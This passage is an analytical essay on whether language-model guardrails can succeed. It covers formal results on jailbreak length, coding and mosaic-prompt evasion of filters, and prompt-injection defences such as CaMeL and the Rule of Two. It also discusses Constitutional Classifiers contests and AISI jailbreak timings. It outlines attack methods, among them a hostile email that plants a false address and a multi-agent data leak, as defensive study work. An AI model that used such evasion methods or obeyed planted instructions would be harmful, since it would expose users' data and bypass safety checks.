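Here α is the weight of the bad writer before the model has received any prompt. Training makes α small. The proof shows what a prompt can do to it. When the model continues a text *s*, each writer counts in proportion to how likely he was to have written *s*, so the odds on the bad writer become

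α/(1 − α) × P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*)

An attacker therefore wants sentences that the bad writer is much more likely to produce than the good one. If each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad writer by e^β on average, about (1/β) log(1/α) sentences are enough to cancel the training. The full theorem gives a length of (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4), where ε is how close the attacker wants the model's behaviour to be to the bad writer's.

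The logarithm should worry a defender because making the bad writer much rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt an attacker needs. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. At the bottom of both ranges, the bad writer starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, and each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. The odds are still 20 to 1 against the bad writer after three sentences, but about 7 to 1 in favour after four. If the developer trained the model until the bad writer was a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only one or two more sentences.

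To test this, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the ordinary chat version. The chat version turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, and a protective system prompt delayed the change by about one more. In theory, the attacker's text must grow in proportion to the length of the system prompt. The model's own refusals during a conversation also make the attack harder, because they are sentences that the good writer would have written.

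The theorem needs stronger premises than its usual summary suggests. The paper's abstract refers to any behaviour that has a finite probability, but the theorem requires the model's output distribution to include a badly behaved component that keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the well-behaved component however long the text becomes. A model might have a tiny chance of producing one bad sentence without having such a component. The theorem also applies only to behaviour in the next sentence. A model staying disagreeable after three disagreeable sentences is rather weak evidence that it would write several pages of accurate instructions for a weapon.

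The theorem does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely, so that α is zero, though nobody has a dependable way to show that this has happened. It also does not cover a separate filter, which might well detect several sentences of bad behaviour in a prompt. Wolf and colleagues recommend research on methods that intervene in the model's internal workings while it runs.

### Filters that judge by meaning

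Some filters check a text's wording, for instance against a list of words. Most commercial ones are meant to assess meaning, such as whether a text explains how to commit tax fraud. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments against expecting the second kind to work reliably.

Language models both read and write computer programs, and a provider may want to permit or forbid a program according to what it does when run. Under Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. For example, a program might perform a long calculation and delete the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. A filter that always classified such programs correctly could also tell whether any given calculation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

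Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. Undecidability also means only that any filter must miss some malware or block some harmless programs, not that it must do either often. A filter could stop all malware by blocking every program it cannot show to be harmless, but it would then block a great deal of harmless software too. Antivirus software has the same theoretical limit, and people still find it worth installing.

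The argument from codes also covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which codes the user can read. It also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the user can decode it. If a filter forbids even one text, some code can turn that text into any text the filter permits. Every permitted text might then be an encoded forbidden text, so a consistent filter would have to forbid it too. A consistent filter must therefore permit either everything or nothing.

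A pancake recipe could in principle be encoded malware, but this is so improbable that it is sensible for a filter to let the recipe through. A filter that also reads the user's messages may notice the request to use a code, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such a filter. However, the attack becomes more practical as models improve, because it relies on the model applying the code without mistakes, which models often failed to do in 2023.

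The last argument from Glukhov and colleagues is the hardest to answer, because the attacker's requests need no disguise. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, consists largely of functions that legitimate software also uses. An attacker can ask for each function in a separate conversation and then combine them, a method the paper calls a mosaic prompt. Each answer is harmless, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time correctly allows it, and a filter based on wording is no better at stopping the attack.

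Even if a filter permitted only the answers "yes" and "no", an attacker could still extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions. This is possible in theory, but account monitoring should detect it long before the attacker has the whole page.

The less extreme versions also require the attacker to know which parts to request and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows this may learn little. A programmer who can design ransomware and needs help only with the routine functions saves some time, but someone who could not have designed it gets little help from the pieces unless the model also supplies the plan. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this as a security problem and use access controls and monitoring, though they accept that better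 filters can make attacks harder.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

The broadest claim comes from Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who said in 2024 that anyone claiming to have solved AI security was selling snake oil. His paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) offers a proof that every finite set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it, whatever the design of the AI system. The peer-reviewed journal IEEE Security & Privacy published it in May 2026, and NIST publicised it in June.

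Vassilev's proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. It treats the guardrail as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.

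1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words to it.
2. Take a forbidden prompt *x* and the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*". There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some *x*. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found that *x*, and output it.
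4. The search program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store the number *n*, plus a fixed amount for everything else. For large *n* it is therefore shorter than *n*. It would be a short program that outputs a prompt which no short program can output, and that is a contradiction.

So the checker can never verify such a statement, although many are true. The argument up to this point is close to Chaitin's own reasoning. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy".

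That conclusion does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt, but a filter only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden, and the paper gives no argument connecting the two. The search in step 3 even presupposes some way of listing the forbidden prompts, since it goes through them one by one.

For example, a single line of code can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the letter "e". It can do so even though the policy forbids infinitely many prompts and no checker can prove that the more irregular ones can be output only by long programs.

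A system that refuses everything is another counterexample. It forbids every prompt, and therefore infinitely many, so the theorem applies to it. But no prompt gets an answer from it, so no prompt defeats it. Vassilev does not discuss this case, whereas Glukhov and colleagues explicitly exempt a filter that permits nothing. Restricting the claim to useful systems would exclude this case, but that would be a different theorem, and the existing proof does not use the assumption that the system is useful.

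A second version of the proof covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. It has the same gap and an extra flaw. In one of the two cases that the proof considers, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify this false statement as confirming a theorem about true statements. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, a complete table of verdicts could in principle enforce any policy. Vassilev is surely right that nobody could compile the table, since a single prompt can now be as long as a shelf of books, but that is a practical obstacle unrelated to Gödel's work.

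The paper's informal argument is better. Vassilev gives the example of the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. A more sophisticated filter does not help if all three use the same words. The request for help getting into a wireless router presents the same difficulty. Even without a theorem, these examples show that a guardrail judging intent from the text alone must sometimes refuse an honest user or help a dishonest one.

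### What the existence of a prompt says about its cost

Even if the proof were repaired and showed that every guardrail on a useful model could be defeated by some prompt, an attacker would still have to find that prompt. Every password-protected account can likewise be opened by some string of characters, but the password still protects the account as long as an attacker doesn't have time to try every combination. Twelve random lower-case letters allow about 95 quadrillion combinations.

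NIST's announcement of June 2026 shows that Vassilev accepts this. He points out that his proof contains no instructions for attackers. He wants finding new attacks to take more resources than attackers have. He therefore recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update their guardrails against whatever the red teams find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He would be unlikely to recommend so much work on guardrails if he thought they were futile. In practice his position is close to the view that guardrails are useful because they increase the resources an attacker needs.

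However, prompts that get past guardrails are probably easier to find than passwords. A wrong password usually gives no clue to the right one, but an attacker may learn what to try next from a partial answer or a change in the wording of a refusal. Attackers also don't search at random, since they already know a good deal about how to persuade and mislead in ordinary language.

Of the formal results, only the one by Wolf and colleagues gives much indication of how hard the search is. They produce prompts a few sentences long by training a badly behaved copy of the model and using what it writes. This is easy with an open-weight model such as Llama 2. An attacker can't copy a commercial model's parameters, and would have to hope that sentences from some other badly behaved model work on it too.

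## The view that security must come from outside the model

If a language model can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow, a developer can assume that an attacker already controls the model and use ordinary software to limit what the model can do.

David C recommends a rule from a Twitter exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from someone, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". A stranger who emails a company has no right to search its files or write to its customers, so a model that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The software around the model enforces the rule by withholding the tools, so the rule doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

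This partly answers Schneier's puzzle about the manager who emails her employee a list of tasks. An assistant that reads her email can keep her privileges and do whatever she could have done herself, while a stranger's list achieves nothing. But the software has to identify who wrote each piece of text, and one email thread may contain the words of several people. A strict version of the rule would also stop an assistant from checking its owner's calendar after reading a stranger's request for a meeting, which is something many people want an assistant to do.

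### Which abilities to take away

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent can leak its owner's data if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. Outside communication is hard to remove because an agent can send data out by loading an image from a web address or by showing its owner a link to click. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this weakness. He notes that the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route through which data could leave, so they were already relying on controls outside the model.

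Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

The last property is broader than Willison's, so it also covers an attacker who wants to delete files rather than steal them. If a task needs all three properties, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should use another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until research gives developers a dependable way to detect injections.

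Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot, which could satisfy it in three ways. The bot could read messages only from trusted senders, or run in a test environment with no real data. It could also read everything but send email only to trusted recipients, or after its owner has approved the draft. Only the third option would leave it very useful as an email assistant. Meta acknowledges that the owner might approve a draft without reading it, and that an injection could still put false information in a summary.

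### One hostile email

Suppose a user asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker wrote that email, giving their own address as Bob's new one and asking any assistant reading it to forward the user's password-reset messages there too.

If a filter is the only protection, the assistant processes any message the filter passes with all of the user's privileges. The filter may well flag the request for password resets as an attack. But if the attacker leaves that request out and keeps the change of address, the message looks like thousands of legitimate emails.

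In *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, Vissers describes a real case of this kind. An assistant sorted incoming email by its owner's rules, such as sending invoices to the finance department. His team found that an attacker could control where an email went by adding tags that marked the sender as trusted and the message as an invoice, with a comment telling the assistant to sort by those tags. Vissers argues that a text filter would pass the comment because nothing in it resembles a malicious command. His company, Blue41, sells software that monitors agents' behaviour, so he has a reason to prefer examples that filters miss, but his argument seems right.

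CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, deals with the hostile email differently. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of the reminder to Bob:

1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address. The plan is now fixed, and the privileged model hasn't read a word of the attacker's.
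2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools, and asks for Bob's address. The attacker may well fool this model, but the program accepts only an email address as its answer. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.
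4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from an untrusted email. Such labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, can record where data came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. The attacker's address isn't among them, so the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

CaMeL uses one model to plan actions from the user's request and a second, quarantined model to read untrusted text. Suppose a user asks it to send a reminder to an address in an email, where an attacker has planted a false address and a request to forward password resets. CaMeL doesn't forward the resets, because the plan has no step for that and the quarantined model can't add one. The false address does get through to the sending step, but it is labelled as untrusted and a policy check blocks it. Willison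 had proposed the pair of models in April 2023, but without the labels and policies, so his version would have sent the reminder to the attacker. He called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, wrote that it "seems like an important advance".

With CaMeL, the user can still approve the wrong address. Someone must also write and maintain its policies, which Willison admits he has trouble with even after two decades in application security. People who are asked to confirm too many actions start approving all of them. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

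A reply to the attacker is harder to police than a reminder to Bob, because the user wants to write to that address. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that hidden text in the attacker's email could make the assistant look up confidential information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. Even a careful user could miss them when reading the draft. CaMeL's labels can prevent this if a policy forbids sending private data to anyone without permission to read it, but somebody then has to do the tedious work of deciding which outsiders may have which information.

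### What CaMeL costs

The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated offices, banks, chat channels and travel agencies. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports results for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model. Attacks succeeded 30.66% of the time against the unprotected agent and never against CaMeL. Without attacks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 63.54% to 29.97%. Under attack, the unprotected agent completed 48.27% of its users' tasks, compared with 33.39% for the protected one.

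Stronger models lose less performance when they run under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. That is much smaller than the losses reported in *AgentSys*, though the benchmarks differ, and many businesses would still find it too large.

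Much of the loss occurs because CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before any data is read. An ordinary agent can open a table, see how it is laid out and decide what to do next. For CaMeL, the researchers had to add a description of every tool's output in advance. A request such as "deal with whatever this email asks" is even harder to plan for, because the user hasn't said which actions she wants and the plan can include only those the model foresees.

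A fixed plan is least useful for vague requests, which are also the most open to attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injections repeatedly, telling it only whether each attempt had worked. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user had left the choice of action to the text the agent was reading.

Their tests of ten defences do support the case for controls outside the model. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten stopped nearly all of the benchmark's standard attacks. Only one of those five, Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also kept the success rate of adaptive attacks low.

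A developer might still choose a filter after seeing the results in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026). Of its newly generated attacks, 17.5% succeeded with no defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor but 27.5% with CaMeL. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the security gap may be the difference between three successful attacks and one. An attacker who studied PromptArmor would probably succeed more than 7.5% of the time. The filter therefore looks sensible for an assistant that can do little damage, but a poor choice for one that makes payments.

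Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attack cases against each model. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. For that model on that benchmark, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks without measurably improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how cleverly an attack is worded, but that is an advantage only if somebody eventually finds wording that works against the model.

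They also found that this protection can fail when several agents are connected. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. CaMeL stopped this instruction from changing the plans of the database agent and the coordinator, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model therefore read the attacker's instruction and added an email to the plan, which leaked the data even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

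The researchers had set no policies on where data could go, and a fixed list of permitted recipients might have stopped that email. They propose having agents pass instructions and outside data to one another through separate channels. Averaged over the five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the separate channels.

### Agents that do less

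CaMeL is meant to protect an assistant that can take on almost any task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that such general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they run on today's kind of language model. They advise developers to build agents for narrower jobs, so that untrusted text an agent has read can't trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs, including the two-model arrangement that Willison proposed and one that uses the kind of program CaMeL writes.

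| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
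| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it on the untrusted data | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the search that comes before the answer |

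With map-reduce, the remaining risk can be small. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. It sends each file to a separate model, which can answer only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file forwarded to accounts, but could have done the same by writing an invoice. Such limits would have prevented anything worse than the misrouting that Vissers describes, though not the misrouting itself.

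Context minimisation is the only one of the six designed mainly for a hostile user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The software turns the request into a database search and then deletes the customer's words, so the model that writes the quote never receives the instructions.

Model developers now give their business customers similar advice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds.

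### Schulhoff's attack on the guardrail industry

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he argues that companies are wasting their money on automated red-teaming tools and guardrails, by which he means filters. A vendor runs its red-teaming tool on a customer's chatbot, shows the alarmed customer the attacks that succeeded, and then sells a filter to stop them. Schulhoff objects that the tool would have found attacks against any model on the market, so the customer learns nothing about its own system from the demonstration. The filter's high score usually comes from a fixed set of prompts that people wrote to attack other models.

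He adds that most customers have little to protect. A chatbot with no tools and no access to data gives an attacker nothing they couldn't get from ChatGPT or an open-weight model. An agent that runs code needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can't reach anything valuable. He thinks the real danger lies in agents such as email assistants, for which he recommends strict permissions and people who understand both AI and security.

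Some of Schulhoff's arguments are stronger than others. He points out that the number of possible prompts has a million zeros, so no vendor could test more than a small fraction of them. A random sample can estimate a failure rate however many prompts there are, but attackers don't choose prompts at random, as he says himself when he calls for adaptive tests. He also reports that filters didn't discourage the participants in his live challenges, though people who sign up to break a filter are probably more persistent than most criminals. And a company may reasonably want to stop its chatbot from insulting customers even if the insult is available elsewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count this kind of embarrassment as a real risk, and Schulhoff allows that narrow filters may have some use, for instance to keep a chatbot from discussing competitors.

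Schulhoff has a commercial interest too, since he sells AI red-teaming courses and his team offers private human red-teaming. He also claimed at first that CaMeL fails whenever a task requires both reading and sending email. In February 2026 he added a note saying he had mischaracterised the system and that the attack he described doesn't work against it.

Some vendors accept much of the criticism. In *AI Guardrails Are Useless*, Pelaseyed, the co-founder of an AI-security company, calls most guardrails on the market "security theater". He thinks guardrails are a reasonable idea and blames generic, static products that ignore what a particular agent does.

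Meta has a better reply, although it wasn't answering Schulhoff. It publishes filters, including Prompt Guard, which tries to detect injections, and recommends them as a supplement to the Rule of Two. Strict permissions often end with a request for human approval, and people approve things carelessly. Some useful agents also run in the background, where stopping to ask would defeat the purpose. Meta is therefore investigating whether other AI systems could do some of the approving. If a task needs all three risky abilities, the developer has to rely on a person, a classifier or both, and either can make mistakes. Using both seems unlikely to be worse than using the person alone, unless the classifier makes the person careless, and Schulhoff does think that guardrails make people overconfident.

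### When the user is the attacker

These permissions protect a user from other people's text, but they do little when the user is the attacker and wants only an answer. A model with no access to files, email or any other tool can still answer someone who asks for help with a poison.

Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the main defences against such misuse should also lie outside the model. Their best example is phishing. A phishing email may mention a project's urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by also refusing to write ordinary ones, including a great deal of legitimate marketing. This problem differs from jailbreaking because the user doesn't have to bypass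 anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who could then add misleading context. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

They would therefore put most of the defensive effort where the attacker uses the output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also consider it easier to monitor accounts than to judge each request as it arrives, and favour doing so. An account may contain hundreds of requests, and investigators may be able to compare them with a past attack.

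The essay makes an exception for child sexual abuse material, saying that models should be trained to refuse to produce it because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. An earlier version made the same exception for intimate images of people who haven't consented, but it was removed after a reader pointed out that a model can't know who has consented. A developer can still have the model refuse all nudes, because losing the legitimate ones does much less harm than losing all email. So the case for a refusal depends partly on how much harmless use it would block.

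How far to rely on defences outside the model should also depend on how good those defences are. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes careful judgement. Biological weapons are the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They argued that the information was already on the internet, and that the difficult parts were getting materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the result. Controls on materials are a downstream defence, but their failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, whereas an email scanner that misses one message can usually catch the next. Their argument also weakens as models become able to help with the laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that even the defences that work place a great burden on the rest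 of society.

Schulhoff scorns commercial filters and thinks that only the laboratory that builds a model can stop it from producing harmful information. He thinks this is easier than protecting agents. A developer can train a model never to discuss bombs, but an email assistant has to send some emails and not others.

Denying access is one control outside the model that does work against a hostile user. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that openly available models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Two years later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because of its skill at finding such flaws. The restriction doesn't require the model to judge anyone's intentions, but it shuts out honest users along with attackers.

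## The view that guardrails raise the cost of an attack

A company that sells a chatbot to the public can restrict its most dangerous models, but it has to let millions of strangers use the rest. For those users it relies on refusal training, filters and account monitoring. It concedes that some attackers will get through, but argues that guardrails are still worth having if a bypass takes an expert days and the company is likely to notice. Most would-be attackers aren't experts, the argument goes, and will give up or lose their accounts first.

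Safe-makers similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands a skilled burglar with tools, and the owner relies on an alarm to bring someone within that time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the company's strategy against hackers as "disrupting and adding friction for threat actors" while speeding up the work of defenders.

The argument depends on defence in depth. An attacker who wants hacking help from GPT-5.5 has to get past its filters as well as its refusal training. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model classifies the help the answer would give and blocks the riskiest kinds. OpenAI also monitors accounts and may restrict or ban them. Verified security professionals can apply for looser limits.

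A single forbidden answer is also rarely enough to do great damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so an attacker who completes one step can still fail at the next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a rough model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. A real attacker could retry a failed step or find the answer elsewhere, so the true chance would be higher.

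### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Constitutional Classifiers, developed by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, are probably the best-documented guardrail built on this reasoning. The filters are meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they focus on universal jailbreaks, which work almost every time. A novice who wants to make such a weapon needs detailed help with nearly every step and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A trick that extracts one answer is therefore of little use to them, but a universal jailbreak gives them the equivalent of a model with no guardrails.

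Anthropic builds and uses the filters as follows:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the filters should allow and forbid. For chemistry, it allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without refusal training writes a large number of requests and answers for each item on the list, both harmless and harmful.
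3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. It adds a stock of ordinary harmless text, so that they learn not to flag everything that mentions chemistry.
5. In use, the input classifier checks what the user has written. The output classifier scores the answer again after every token, and cuts it off as soon as the score passes a threshold.

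Because the rules are in English, staff can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting to collect enough real attacks. The token-by-token scoring lets users read an answer as the model writes it, which they expect from a chatbot.

### The tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues first let outsiders attack a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such contests, and about 183 actively participated. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got all ten answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that an unguarded model would give. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with an uncertainty range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained a method that worked on all ten questions.

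Nine reports did contain answers to more than six questions, which supports Willison's complaint that a contest for universal jailbreaks leaves out partial ones. Under a stricter rule, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report had more than five. Many of the best scores also came from exploiting weaknesses in the language model that graded the answers. Participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or asked for an answer so long that it was bound to contain some of the expected terms. The filters therefore probably worked better than the scores suggest.

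But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A filter that refuses so many requests should be hard to get past, but it could not have been released as a product.

To make a version that customers might tolerate, Anthropic trained smaller classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons and tested them with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which could be chance. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic had designed some of the prompts to evade classifiers of this kind, but the test was still static.

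Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of prompts from the contest to measure what each layer contributed. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the ordinary model, so refusal training added very little, at least against people who had already learned to phrase their questions innocently. Adding an input filter reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The output filter stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the input filter missed, which is good evidence that the two filters fail on different prompts.

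In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on its website, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four entrants obtained all eight answers in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

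The 3,700-hour total includes the time of everyone who failed, so it is a misleading measure of the effort this jailbreak took. A defender has to worry about the fastest attacker, who needed less than a week.

Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it would normally investigate users who kept setting them off and retrain the filters if it found a gap. Both points are fair for chemical weapons, but the one about grading is much weaker for hacking, because an attacker can run the code a model supplies and see within seconds whether it works.

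### A cheaper version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix two weaknesses that further testing had exposed in the filters. Attackers could scatter the parts of a forbidden request through a long, innocent-looking text and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model answer in a private code, for instance by referring to chemicals as food flavourings, so that a filter that checked only the answer missed the harmful content.

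Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This made private codes easier to detect but took 50% more computation. They then put a lighter filter in front, so that the exchange classifier examined only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first filter is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe also works better alongside a separate classifier than a second classifier would, because its mistakes overlap less with the first classifier's.

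The researchers ran a contest to attack each version. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
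|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | None in the contest | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final version is the most robust, but the contest produced too few vulnerabilities to establish this. If that version were as weak as the original filters, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The differences among the three newer versions could easily be due to chance. In a footnote, the researchers add that experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage filter, using automated tools and substantial effort.

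The saving in money is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing cost at about 1%, down from 23.7%, which removes a strong reason for a company to leave such filters out. The post also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison overstates the new design's advantage, because the researchers' own version of the old filters refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and both intermediate versions refused less traffic than the final one.

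Even a successful jailbreak may make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 during a test of graduate-level science, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A model that scores 32.3% would be little use to a weapon-maker. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

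### How long the government's experts took

The best independent evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its testers pose as attackers, with the companies' cooperation, and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the earlier model to answer requests about biological weapons and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get the later one to do so.

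AISI has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Defenders therefore cannot count on the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about five hours to get past one model's guardrails against biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. He called time "a pretty rough metric" and said that defenders were still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

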